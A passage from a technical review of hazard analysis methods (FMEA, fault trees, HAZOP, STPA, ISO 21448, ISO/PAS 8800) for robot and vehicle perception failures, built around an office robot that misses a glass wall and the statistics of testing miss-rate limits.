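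FMEA is also biased towards components that break. The UK Ministry of Defence's *1.1. FMEA/FMECA* describes the method's primary use as verifying that single component failures cannot cause catastrophic system failure, and lists finding electrical and mechanical hazards as an advantage. A working lidar in front of glass has no such fault. Analysts will include the three glass rows in the table only if they treat known limitations as failure modes, as Hawkins and colleagues say they should. Because FMEA considers one failure at a time, it can also miss combinations, such as a weakened laser in a smoky corridor.

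### A fault tree for the glass wall

A fault tree is designed to show how combinations of events can cause an accident. The analyst writes the accident at the top and asks which events, alone or together, would be enough to cause it, then asks the same about each of those events until reaching causes that need no further explanation. On a branch marked "all of", every event must happen, while on one marked "any of", a single event is enough.

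- Robot hits glass wall, which requires all of:
  - R: the planned route crosses the glass
  - The robot does not stop in time, because of any of:
    - B: the brakes do not respond
    - L: the detector reports the wall too late
    - The detector never reports the wall, because of any of:
      - S: too little light returns from the pane
      - D: the lidar receives light from the pane but does not report it
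      - F: a filter or the map update deletes the reading

The accident happens when R and (B or L or S or D or F) is true. This gives five minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the accident: R with B, R with L, R with S, R with D, and R with F.

R is in every path to the accident, so preventing it would block them all. The developers could mark the glass walls on a stored plan of the building and forbid routes through them. This needs no new sensor, but the robot must locate itself accurately, and somebody has to update the plan when the office installs a new partition.

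Adding an ultrasonic sensor introduces a new event, U, in which that sensor also fails to detect the wall in time. A collision through L, S or D now requires U as well, so those pairs become triples. R with B remains a pair because a second sensor does not affect the brakes. If the ultrasonic and lidar readings pass through the same filter, R with F also remains a pair, and the robot can still hit the wall even when both sensors work. A fault tree makes this easy to find, but only if the analyst knows that the channels share a filter and includes the shared filter in the tree.

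Each event in a fault tree can also be given a probability. Multiplying the probabilities under an "all of" branch is correct only when the events are independent, and failures of two sensors facing the same obstacle often are not. Treating events as yes-or-no is also a simplification, since the amount of light that returns from glass changes continuously with angle.

A more basic limit is that a tree covers only the accident at its top. The tree for glass will not reveal the hazard of a stepladder lying in the corridor, and even its own branches may be incomplete. Brosque and Halder used a method called STPA to identify five perception causes for a haul truck failing to stop for an obstacle. In one of them, the software does not register the position of an object in the path. The tree for glass needs another branch for a pane that the robot detects but puts in the wrong position.

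### Adapting HAZOP to learned perception

Engineers designed these methods for systems with a written specification of their intended behaviour. A neural network has no line of code that defines what counts as a person. Molloy and McDermid therefore apply the guidewords to the outputs of perception, such as the reported distance to a vehicle, and do not analyse the network's internal steps.

They started from eleven standard guidewords and dropped "before" and "after", because it matters which objects are in the world model, not the order in which they entered it. They added "intermittent", partly because of the car operated by Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its software kept changing the pedestrian's classification and discarded the record of past movement each time, so it could not predict where the pedestrian was going.

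Molloy and McDermid define their guidewords differently from SACE, although McDermid is an author of both documents. In SACE, "part of" means that the detector finds only part of an object, whereas Molloy and McDermid use it for an element that the detector misses altogether. They concede that several of their guidewords overlap and that experience might reduce them to false positives and false negatives. A team using either list should write down its own definitions first, or two analysts may fill in the same row with different failures.

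The analysis begins with a scenario that states the type of road, the vehicle's goal, the conditions at the start, and what would count as success or failure. For each item of information the vehicle uses, analysts go through the guidewords and record the deviation, the hazard, the situation, the consequences, the possible causes and any new safety requirements. In one worked example, a camera system keeps a car in the centre of its lane. If the system recognises an extra area as drivable (the guideword "as well as"), the car may drive onto the hard shoulder on a motorway, or onto the pavement in a town. Separating the situations is useful because the same error endangers different people in each.

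Some rows lead to simple protections. A negative distance from a forward-facing radar would place the other vehicle behind the sensor, so the software should reject the value. Molloy and McDermid accept that this may seem obvious, but they mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

The tables also show how easily analysts make mistakes. The table for automatic emergency braking lists early braking as the effect of overestimating the distance, when the car would in fact brake too late. The paper's table for cruise control has the equivalent case correct. Because of the mistake, a possible collision is recorded only as "driver frustration". With hundreds of similar rows to fill in, a team needs someone who did not write the table to check it.

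The paper shows that analysts can apply the method to lane centring, cruise control and emergency braking. It does not compare the method with another or count the hazards that designers would otherwise have missed. Molloy and McDermid were trying the method on a small delivery robot in a university building, but give no results. They analyse each type of sensor separately because each can fail in its own way, and leave failures that affect several sensors at once for later work. To limit the effort, they suggest that manufacturers share hazard lists, as in civil aviation, where engineers extend a standard list when an aircraft has an unusual feature such as steerable main landing gear.

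### A checklist of visual hazards

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guidewords to everything that affects an image before and after it reaches the camera. They modelled vision as a flow of information from light sources, through air or another medium, to objects, then into the camera's optics and electronics, and finally to the software. They defined a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information along the way.

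The model has seven locations, such as "medium" and "object", with 52 parameters in total. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations. At least three authors worked on each location before the group compared results. Some combinations had no sensible meaning and others had several, so the final list has 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger say the work involved nine computer vision experts over one year.

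One entry combines the reflectance of objects with the guideword "close". In this entry, a reflective object is nearer to the camera than expected, so the reflection is large and the software mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. This could easily happen to a robot beside a mirrored office wall. Another entry concerns an object with no texture.

Zendel and colleagues then used the list to examine three image datasets commonly used to test stereo vision. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to stereo. KITTI, a set of street scenes, contained 76 of these 289, or about a quarter. The two indoor Middlebury sets contained 57 and 34. All three datasets lacked many of the effects caused by several light sources, the medium, or the sensor itself, so an algorithm could score well on them without being tested under those conditions.

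The experts also marked where hazards appeared in the images, and the researchers ran six stereo algorithms on the same images. For every algorithm and image set, wrong pixels were 1.05 to 2.23 times as common in the marked areas as in the images as a whole. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the marked areas does not explain the result. The evidence is weakest for the street scenes. Their correct distances came from a laser scanner, which was also affected by reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied distances for only 37% of the pixels in the marked areas, so the comparison left out most of the places where errors were likely.

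A follow-up by Zendel and colleagues, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), used nine algorithms and five image collections, and again found that frames with hazards tended to be the difficult ones. For the office robot, such a list is useful for planning tests. If nobody has photographed a mirrored wall at close range, the list's entry for that hazard describes the missing picture. A lidar or ultrasonic sensor would need its own list, though, because it emits its own light or sound.

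### Failure modes of classifiers and their training

FMEA can treat each wrong label as a failure mode. Suppose the office robot's detector chooses between "person", "furniture" and "nothing". It can be wrong in six ways, some more serious than others. Labelling a person as nothing may lead to a collision. Labelling a person as furniture makes the robot pass too close, while labelling furniture as a person only makes it slow down unnecessarily.

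Ordinary accuracy does not reflect these differences. If the detector is shown 1,000 people and 1,000 chairs, and labels one person as furniture and 20 chairs as people, it makes 21 errors. Halving the errors on chairs would improve its accuracy ten times as much as correcting the one error that could hurt someone.

In 2019, Salay and colleagues introduced CFMEA, a version of FMEA for classification. According to *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), it can identify failure modes and levels of risk in the perception models of automated vehicles. *The missing link* (2021), a later paper by Salay and colleagues, extends the idea to accidents by bounding the probability that a misperception leads to a crash, assuming all other components work as designed.

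More recent work analyses failures earlier, in the development of the model. Torc's *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) applies FMEA to an eleven-step machine learning process that begins with requesting and collecting data. For the office robot, a failure at the collection step might be photographing only buildings with plaster walls. The detector would then have no examples of glass to learn from, and the remedy would be to check the photographs against the operating domain before training. This version of FMEA can find why a detector is weak, but developers still need to analyse the detector's output to learn how the weakness affects the robot. In *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), the method's developers extend this process and call the result "proven" and "practice-driven".

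### Hazards that nobody imagined

All of these methods rely on people to think of the entries. When discussing operation outside the intended domain, Hawkins and colleagues admit that people can analyse only what they can imagine. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *1.1 Identifying hazards* also acknowledges that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete.

The effects of a detector failure are easier to identify than the causes, because a detector's list of objects can be wrong in a fairly small number of ways: an object can be missing, extra, misplaced, mislabelled or late. An analyst who has never thought of a foil balloon can still write "obstacle not reported", and can require the robot to move slowly enough that a collision does little damage. But to choose a second sensor, the engineer must know the cause. An ultrasonic sensor detects glass well but thick curtains poorly, and the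 engineer cannot work out from the guide word "less" which of them is in the building.

Molloy and McDermid respond to the related objection that competent designers would catch these problems anyway. They reply that where this is true, the analysis confirms that the component is suitable, and that vehicles on the road still have such problems. Their examples show that ordinary design practice misses obvious failures. The examples are much weaker evidence that HAZOP would have prevented these failures, because the guidewords were partly based on reported failures. A fairer test would give analysts a new detector and compare their predictions with its later failures.

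The CV-HAZOP experiments come closer to a test. They show that the hazards on the list make vision harder, but not how many hazards are missing from it. The checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's dissertation (2023), *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*, so nine experts working for a year seem to have left some out.

Developers could estimate how many hazards an analysis has missed by having two teams analyse the same detector separately. If one team finds 40 hazards and the other 30, with 24 in common, the standard capture-recapture estimate, which biologists use to count animals, is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 hazards. The teams found 46 between them, so about four would be missing. The estimate assumes that the teams overlook hazards independently. Two groups of camera engineers with the same training probably overlook the same ones, which makes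 the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

It therefore helps to choose analysts with different knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues advise including people who understand the places where the robot will operate. In an office, this might include the cleaner, who knows which panes get polished and when, and where people leave the stepladder.

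## Finding the surroundings and decisions that turn a miss into harm

Whether a missed detection hurts anyone depends on where the robot is and what it does next. If the office robot fails to detect a glass wall alongside its corridor, it will probably drive past without trouble, but if it is heading for the meeting room behind the wall, it will hit the glass. A HAZOP on the detector records both cases as "glass wall missing from the list". To tell them apart, analysts have to start from the building, the robot's decisions, or the commands that control its movement.

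### Objects that have nothing to do with the job

Designers of a delivery robot think about parcels, doors and lifts because the job involves them, but they have less reason to think about a mirror or a stepladder. Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014) ran into this problem at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, as they describe in *Environmental Hazard Analysis*. In six sessions in 2011, they analysed the design of a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch the drink from a bar and carry it to the customer. They used guidewords meant for software, such as "omission", "late" and "subtle" (a wrong value that looks plausible).

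The team used the guidewords to find many internal failures, such as a gripper that drops a cup. But they could not judge how serious a failure was without knowing what the robot might meet, so they kept discussing its surroundings. A robot waiter that crosses the room too fast might hit a chair or a child, and no guideword prompted anyone to think of the child. The only outside objects that came up were those in the waiter's task description. Dogramadzi and colleagues found the same gap in a published analysis of the RobuWalker, a robot that helps people stand up and walk. It can cross a room by itself to reach the person who called it, yet the published hazards included nothing else that might be in the room.

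Their remedy, Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, has analysts go through the surroundings before they analyse the robot's internal failures. The guidewords are categories of things the robot could meet:

| Category | Guidewords | Examples for the office robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Atrium, polished floor, glass wall, low sun |
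| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, linear, surface, volumetric | Lamp, trailing cable, spilt water, stepladder |
| Agents | Automatic systems, other robots, animals, humans | Automatic trolley, cleaning robot, guide dog, visitor |

For each item, analysts record how the robot normally interacts with it, how that could go wrong, what would follow and what would prevent it.

Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that their object categories are complete, since any shape is like a point, a line, a surface or a solid. They are right, but an analyst could still fail to think of a glass wall, even though it has a place in the table. They also define the categories by the shape the robot perceives through its sensors, which is a problem because a lidar often perceives no shape where a clean pane stands. For missed detections, it would be better to classify objects by their real shape.

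The trials were small. At a workshop in September 2011, four people spent less than two hours on the robot waiter. They found many safety requirements, but needed help from the method's inventors and ignored one column of the worksheet. Another group analysed a search-and-rescue robot. They suggested scanning the ground with sonar, cameras and lasers to detect the edge of a vertical drop, a remedy similar to the one SACE proposes for the translucent wall. However, nobody involved knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the hazards identified.

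The largest trial was a master's project on a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list included walking sticks, pets, spilt beads, and full-height windows and mirrors, so the method put glass on the list without any analysis of a sensor. This is weak evidence, because the student brainstormed the list without visiting a care home, worked through only part of it, and had no comparison group using ordinary guidewords.

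The work also grows quickly with the number of tasks and places. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect it to become too expensive to do by hand for more sophisticated robots, and suggest that such robots should identify new kinds of object while operating. That might work for an unfamiliar trolley, but not for glass that leaves no trace in the robot's readings.

### What is true, what the robot believes and what it does

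Osborne and colleagues developed Decision Safety Analysis with the York delivery robots as their test case. The analysis starts from the points where a robot has to make a decision. Analysts list the features of the surroundings that matter to the decision, and then the robot's options, which are few because a robot controls only its speed and direction. They combine each option with the actual state of those features and the state recorded in the robot's world model. They then work out the outcome of every combination and write requirements to prevent the dangerous ones.

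Osborne and colleagues illustrate this with a blind corner. For a glass wall across the robot's path, the same procedure gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations:

| What the robot does | Glass there, robot believes it is there | Glass there, robot believes the way is clear | No glass, robot believes it is there | No glass, robot believes the way is clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going at the same speed | Dangerous: collision | Dangerous: collision | Safe, but the planner has a fault | Correct |
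| Keeps going more slowly | Dangerous, though less severe | Dangerous, though less severe | Safe, but the planner has a fault | Safe but slow |
| Takes another route | Correct | Safe by luck | Safe but longer | Safe but longer |
| Stops and waits | Safe, but no delivery | Safe by luck | Dangerous if sudden, with someone behind | Dangerous if sudden, with someone behind |

When the robot fails to detect glass in its path, a correctly working planner can still drive on because its information shows a clear path. The remedy therefore has to improve that information or limit the damage. Osborne and colleagues mention adding a diverse sensor as one such design change. If the robot has detected the glass and drives on anyway, the planner is at fault and another sensor would make no difference.

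The entries marked "safe by luck" matter for testing because a robot that fails to detect the pane but happens to turn away before reaching it would pass a test that only counts collisions.

Beliefs in the table are either true or false. A third value, "unknown", would cover the invalid readings that a depth camera can return from glass and add eight combinations.

For the York robots, the analysis produced 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building management system. Osborne and colleagues still used HAZOP, but only at the points in their task flowcharts that could contribute to a dangerous decision. To test this shortcut, they also applied HAZOP at every point, which produced 834 lines of analysis but no additional safety requirements for the robots.

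That is a large saving if it also holds for other systems. Osborne and colleagues don't say how many hours either analysis took, and they make no claim beyond one robot system in a building they could largely control. Both analyses also relied on the same flowcharts, so a glass door left out of the flowcharts would be missing from both. And if the same people did both, as seems likely, they already knew the shorter method's results when they wrote the 834 lines.

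The method also depends on a complete description of the operating domain. If nobody has listed glass walls, for example, the analysis will have no table for them. Osborne and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and suggest a later version of the Bristol survey as one way to identify the relevant features.

### Tracing a missing stop command to a wrong belief

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT published in the early 2010s, treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents can happen even when every part works as intended, if the parts interact badly. Berger's *STPA Guide* (2024), written at the Finnish research centre VTT, describes four steps. First, analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Second, they draw a diagram of the controllers, the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives.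 Third, they work out when each command would be unsafe, and fourth, why a controller might act unsafely.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the office robot's stop command, they are:

- Not given: the glass is within braking distance and the robot does not brake.
- Given when it causes a hazard: the robot brakes hard for a phantom object while someone is walking close behind.
- Given at the wrong time: the robot brakes too late to stop before the glass.
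- Ended too soon or applied too long: the pane disappears from the next scan, and the robot sets off again towards it.

*RL-STPA* (2026) has a similar list for a drone with a learned controller. The list includes an avoidance manoeuvre too weak to clear the obstacle. A HAZOP on the detector would not find this, because the drone may have detected the obstacle correctly.

Analysts could trace the missing stop command at the glass wall back like this:

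1. The robot does not brake because the planner has a clear route for the next three metres.
2. The planner has a clear route because the world model marks the floor as free.
3. The world model marks the floor as free because the mapping software counts laser beams passing through a place as evidence that nothing is there, a rule that fails for glass.

In STPA, the controller's belief is called its process model. Here the belief is wrong although no part has failed. The same command could also be missing if the developers have stored the glass walls on a map but the robot's estimate of its own position is half a metre out. Its estimate of where the glass is would then be wrong by the same distance. An ultrasonic sensor could help in both cases, provided that the planner does not give the map priority over the sensor.

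In the talk *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Negri (2026), head of robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, applies STPA to a warehouse robot that drives among workers at up to two metres per second. The robot has an all-round lidar, a forward-facing depth camera and a neural network that combines their readings. Negri lists nine unsafe control actions, including failing to command a stop when a person is within braking distance.

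Several scenarios could lead to harm. In one, a passing robot blocks part of the lidar's view for 67 milliseconds and a person steps into the blocked area. In another, workers wear yellow vests that do not match the network's training data. Negri describes the vest case as a flawed process model with no component failure. In a third, the robot stops too late because 15 people and eight robots in the scene raise the total processing delay to 116 milliseconds. Each component is still within its specification, but Negri wants 95% of stop commands issued within 100 milliseconds of detecting a person.

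The scenarios are more convincing as prompts than as estimates of danger. At two metres per second, the robot travels only 13 centimetres in 67 milliseconds, so the brief blockage would matter mainly if the person were already very close or the software took much longer to detect them afterwards. Negri's slides list all eight resulting safety requirements as satisfied by a proposed new design, but the simulations were still in progress and the first pilot, with ten robots, had no date yet.

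STPA takes a lot of work. Berger recommends a team with an STPA practitioner and at least one expert on the system, and warns that even a narrow system can lead to an extensive analysis. Published robot examples therefore tend to be partial. In *An STPA Safety Analysis Case Study of a Collaborative Robot Application* (2021), Adriaensen, Pintelon and colleagues studied a heavy-load arm on a mobile base but limited the analysis to a single controller. In *Case Study Analysis of STPA on an Industrial Cooperative Robot* (2023), Pissoort, Vanoost and colleagues list losses and hazards for autonomous mobile robots, and say that real-world examples and practical guidance are still hard to find.

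Narrowing the scope of an analysis saves time but can leave out the hazard. Berger's example is a driverless machine that carries goods around an industrial site. Its safety sensors detect people at up to four metres, but it needs about 15 metres to stop from full speed. It also has lidar and radar, which may detect people much further away. Berger leaves the safety functions out of the analysis and assumes that the machine can stop within the distance it observes. An analyst looking for errors in the machine's estimate of free space would want to check that assumption first.

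### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 calls for a systematic search for a system's functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. It covers planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and foreseeable misuse separately. The office robot's planner might treat a route that was clear this morning as still clear. Its lidar might miss a glass pane at an angle with a pale wall behind it. Misuse includes ordinary carelessness, such as the 2021 draft's example of a user who opens a door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view.

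Engineers can draw some triggering conditions from existing knowledge. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) includes a passage of the standard that refers to known triggering conditions from outside information and lessons learnt. For example, a robot maker could start with published tests of lidar on glass and then survey its own buildings.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how engineers define the operating domain, identify triggering conditions, write scenarios around them, and turn the scenarios into concrete test cases. The number of cases grows quickly with each added factor. Four kinds of glass, three levels of dirt, three backgrounds and six angles of approach make 216 cases, and adding three driving speeds makes 648. Knowing the physics helps reduce that number. For a clear pane, angle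 and background matter most, so a team could test those closely and sample the rest.

Engineers then judge whether the robot's response to each condition is acceptable. If it is not, they can modify the system, restrict what it does or hand control to a person.

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The slanted pane is an unknown hazardous scenario until a survey of the building makes it a known one. If the developers add a sensor that detects the pane and tests confirm that the robot stops in time, the scenario becomes known and safe. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes the overall aim as showing that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown hazardous ones.

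Engineers cannot count the unknown hazardous scenarios directly. They can only infer that few remain, for example when long tests in varied conditions stop producing surprises, and how much testing that takes is a statistical question. The number can also rise when the robot or its surroundings change. A new sensor may solve the problem of glass but have untested weaknesses of its own. In an office, a new partition or more thorough cleaning could create a scenario that did not exist during testing. Such changes are one reason the 2022 edition of the standard added a clause on monitoring after release.

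Simulation can speed up parts of the search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) uses AI to write layouts with features such as clutter, narrow passages and blocked views, then runs them in a simulator. A layout counts as a triggering condition if the system breaks a safety constraint at any point in the run. The layouts consist of symbols on a coordinate grid, so they are good for finding awkward arrangements of objects. They are unlikely to reveal that a lidar misses clean glass at 30°, since that depends on how light behaves at the glass.

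*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that running the search alongside the work on broken parts takes extra effort, because engineers have to keep the results under ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 consistent. Some causes also don't fit clearly under either standard. Possenti and colleagues give the example of a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside. If separate teams handle broken parts and weather, each may leave this problem to the other.

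### What each method finds and costs

| Method | Starts from | What it contributes on the glass wall | What it can easily miss | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental survey | Everything the robot could meet | Puts full-height glass on the list | Why the sensor fails to detect it | Small for one building, but grows quickly with tasks and places |
| Decision Safety Analysis | The robot's choices | Shows which actions are dangerous and whether the planner could prevent them | Anything absent from the operating domain | 16 combinations for each true-or-false feature with four options, plus a targeted HAZOP |
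| STPA | Commands and feedback | Traces the missing stop command to a rule in the mapping software | Anything outside the chosen scope | High, and needs someone who knows the method |
| ISO 21448 search | The system's limits and the operating domain | Finds the angles and backgrounds at which the lidar fails | Conditions unlike any that engineers have met or imagined | High, with many tests and monitoring after release |

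None of these sources compares all four methods on one robot, and only the York comparison sets the output of two methods side by side. The table therefore shows what each method is for but does not rank them.

For a single robot on one floor, developers could reasonably walk the routes with someone who works in the building, list what is there, and draw up a decision table for each item that could lie in the robot's path. They could then search in detail for triggering conditions only for objects whose tables contain dangerous combinations. For example, they would need to test a glass wall across a delivery route at many angles, but not a glass cabinet in a room the robot never enters. STPA probably becomes worth the effort when the robot shares lifts, doors or routes with other machines, because the interactions are then harder to see by examining decisions one at a time.

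## Setting and testing a limit on missed obstacles

A decision table can show that it is dangerous for the office robot to drive on towards glass it has not detected. But the table does not set a limit on how often this may happen, and without a limit a tester cannot decide whether the robot has passed.

### From an accident limit to a miss limit

The limit comes from a product of three factors:

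rate of harm = rate of encounters × chance of a miss per encounter × chance that a miss causes harm

An encounter is one approach to one obstacle, however many scans the robot makes on the way.

Suppose the robot passes 200 glass panels a day and its developers will accept at most one collision with glass in ten years. To be cautious, they assume that every miss leads to a collision and count every collision as harm. In ten years the robot passes 200 × 365 × 10 = 730,000 panels, so it may miss at most one in 730,000, or about 1.4 in a million.

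Showing with 95% confidence that the robot meets this limit takes about 2.2 million independent encounters without a miss, or 30 years of one robot's normal work. If the true chance of a miss is p, the robot gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p equals the limit, this probability falls below 5% after about 3/p encounters, so completing that many without a miss gives 95% confidence. If the robot misses once during the test, the total needed rises to about 3.5 million encounters.

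A test that allows no misses also fails many robots that meet the limit. A robot whose true miss chance is half the limit would complete the 2.2 million encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, calculated how much data a developer should plan for instead. For a limit of one miss in 1,000 encounters, about 3,000 encounters without a miss would be enough for 95% confidence. But if the true rate is one in 2,000, a developer who wants an 80% chance of passing needs 19,439 encounters, of which up to 12 can be misses. Scaled to the office robot's limit, this longer test would take about 14 million encounters.

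The developers could relax the limit by dropping the assumption that every miss ends in a collision, since many panels only line the corridor. If only one miss in 50 led to a collision, the robot could miss one panel in 14,600, and about 44,000 encounters without a miss would be enough. They would need evidence for the one-in-50 figure, though, and a change in delivery routes could make it wrong.

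### When a detection comes too late

To stop in time, the robot must detect the glass from a distance of at least

d = vt + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t the time from detection to braking, and a its deceleration. At 1.5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the robot travels 0.45 metres before it brakes and 1.125 metres while braking. It must therefore detect the glass at least 1.6 metres ahead, measured from its front edge and not from the sensor. If a wet floor halves the braking, the distance grows to 2.7 metres.

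The same formula can grade late detections by how hard the robot would have to brake. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses peak braking demand to measure the effect of missed detections. If the office robot first detects the pane at 1.2 metres, it must brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 0.8 metres, the required braking rises to 3.2 metres per second squared, about three times what its brakes can deliver.

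### From frames to encounters

Detector scores usually count frames, meaning single images or scans. Suppose the office robot scans ten times a second and can first detect a pane from four metres away. It then makes 16 scans before it reaches the 1.6-metre mark, and one good detection may be enough to stop it.

Two detectors with the same per-frame miss rate can differ greatly in how often they miss an obstacle entirely. Suppose both miss glass in 5% of frames. If the first misses frames at random, the chance that it misses all 16 frames of an encounter is practically zero. If the second detects 19 out of 20 panes in every frame and never detects the twentieth, it misses the glass in 5% of encounters.

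Glass is closer to the second case. The angle of approach, the cleanliness of the pane and the wall behind it barely change in the 1.6 seconds that those scans take. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains more generally that lasting features of the object and its surroundings largely determine whether a detector can find it. Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore recommend assuming the worst case unless there is strong evidence otherwise. In that case, the miss rate per encounter equals the miss rate in the best frame of the approach.

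*The missing link* shows how much depends on this assumption, using the example of a car approaching a stopped car with a lidar detector running at ten frames a second. Tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more frames without braking can then make a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames, out of at most 55 in the approach. In ordinary scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames. Allowing for sampling error raises this rate to 6.7%. If frames are independent, that gives about one dangerous miss in 87,000 encounters.

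In crowded scenes the detector missed a slightly smaller share of frames, 4.5%, but there were only 67 such frames. The margin raises that rate to 11% and the calculated miss rate to about one in 500 encounters. Crowded scenes make up roughly 4% of the total but contribute almost 90% of the calculated risk, mainly because there was so little data on them.

Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses are not independent for unusual cars, because a detector that has missed such a car is likely to keep missing it. If the detector never registers one car in 1,000, it misses at least one encounter in 1,000. That is 87 times the miss rate for ordinary scenes, but the per-frame score worsens by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

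A mediocre per-frame detection rate can also be enough to avoid a collision. In one simulated scenario in *CarlaNCAP* (2025), a car detected another road user in only 89.2% of frames and still avoided a collision in every run.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a camera-based stop-sign detector. BSI, the British standards body, published the example.

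Hawkins starts from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and divides it by the number of signs the car should pass in that distance. This gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Hawkins then accounts for the camera's frame rate, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and its stopping distance. The resulting requirement is to detect stop signs in the right place in 95% of frames within 80 metres. Other requirements deal with false detections and limit position errors to 1.2 metres.

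Hawkins then combines these into a single requirement, that the detector achieve a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds the objects present, doesn't report absent ones and draws boxes accurately. The detector must reach 0.90 across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness and damage to the sign. People outside the development team assembled the test images and deliberately included extra extreme conditions, some created by adding haze to existing pictures. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

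The example is useful because it connects a requirement for the whole car to a number that a machine learning team can test, but parts of that connection are incomplete. Hawkins gives no figure for the permitted misses per 1,000 miles, so nobody can check whether 95% of frames is strict enough. The missed 5% could be scattered over many signs, or could all come from one sign in 20 that is half hidden by a branch. A detector can also miss more signs and keep the same mAP score if it makes fewer false detections. Hawkins accepts that developers must justify the 0.90 against all the original requirements, but does not give that justification. The haze level measures how strongly the testers altered an image, so someone still has to relate it to visibility on a real road.

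### Whether a target still holds in rain or at a distance

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality*, examined whether a lidar detector that meets a target in one condition still meets it in another. Each detector consisted of four neural networks trained separately to find cars. The software rejected a detection if the networks' estimates of the car's position and size differed too much, or if their confidence scores for the car were too low. The target was a limit, such as 1%, on the average share of accepted detections that were wrong.

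Patel and Jung chose the rejection threshold using recordings from one condition and applied it unchanged to another. They did this between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own detector. They then used a statistical test to determine whether the target held, failed, or could not be judged because there was too little data.

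With every frame treated as independent, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite answer. At the 1% limit, the only consistent failure came from moving a threshold from nuScenes to KITTI. At a looser 10% limit, thresholds also failed in most repeats after a move from near to far cars or from clear weather to rain. Where a transferred threshold met the 1% limit, it rejected at least 71% of the correct detections.

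This trade-off is bad for collision avoidance. The target counts only false detections, but rejecting a correct detection leaves the planner with no information about a real car. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target for missed objects.

Patel and Jung also found that they had far less evidence than the number of frames suggested, because consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same position. When they counted each continuous recording as one observation, only 5 of the 240 tests were conclusive, all at the 10% limit. For each condition, showing that a threshold meets the 1% limit takes at least 299 recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, and none of the accepted detections can be false. The nuScenes validation data contain 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

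The same applies to the office robot. Ten thousand scans of ten panes are closer to ten tests than to 10,000.

### What follows a miss

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models how often missed hazards lead to accidents for a self-driving car. The model has eight driving states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates of moving between states come from recordings of human drivers. When a hazard appears, the simulated car may detect it at once or overlook it for a while, and an accident may follow.

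If the chance of overlooking each hazard is one in 1,000 and the planner makes no mistakes when detection is prompt, the model gives about a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. Cutting the chance of overlooking a hazard tenfold cuts the accident risk about tenfold. Overlooked hazards add most to the risk of serious accidents in fast driving between intersections, so Popov and colleagues would improve detection there first.

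In another set of runs, with perfect perception and a planner failure rate of 0.00001, the chance of a serious accident rose to 1.2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the planner. The comparison is hard to interpret because one input is a chance per hazard and the other is a rate over time.

The results also depend heavily on the chance that a miss causes harm, which Popov and colleagues had to assume. If the car met one hazard an hour, it would overlook about nine in 9,100 hours. A 0.1% chance of a serious accident in that time would then mean that only about one overlooked hazard in 9,000 caused one, and the share would be smaller if the car met more hazards per hour. In these runs, the car always detects an overlooked hazard eventually, after an average of 0.8 to 3 seconds depending on the state, and cannot crash before it does.

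That may be reasonable for a car braking ahead, but it would be far too optimistic for a clean pane at a slant, because the office robot may not detect the pane at all before hitting it. Popov and colleagues see their model mainly as a design aid. Developers can vary an unknown value, see whether the accident risk changes much, and focus on measuring the values that matter.

### Rare conditions and staged glass tests

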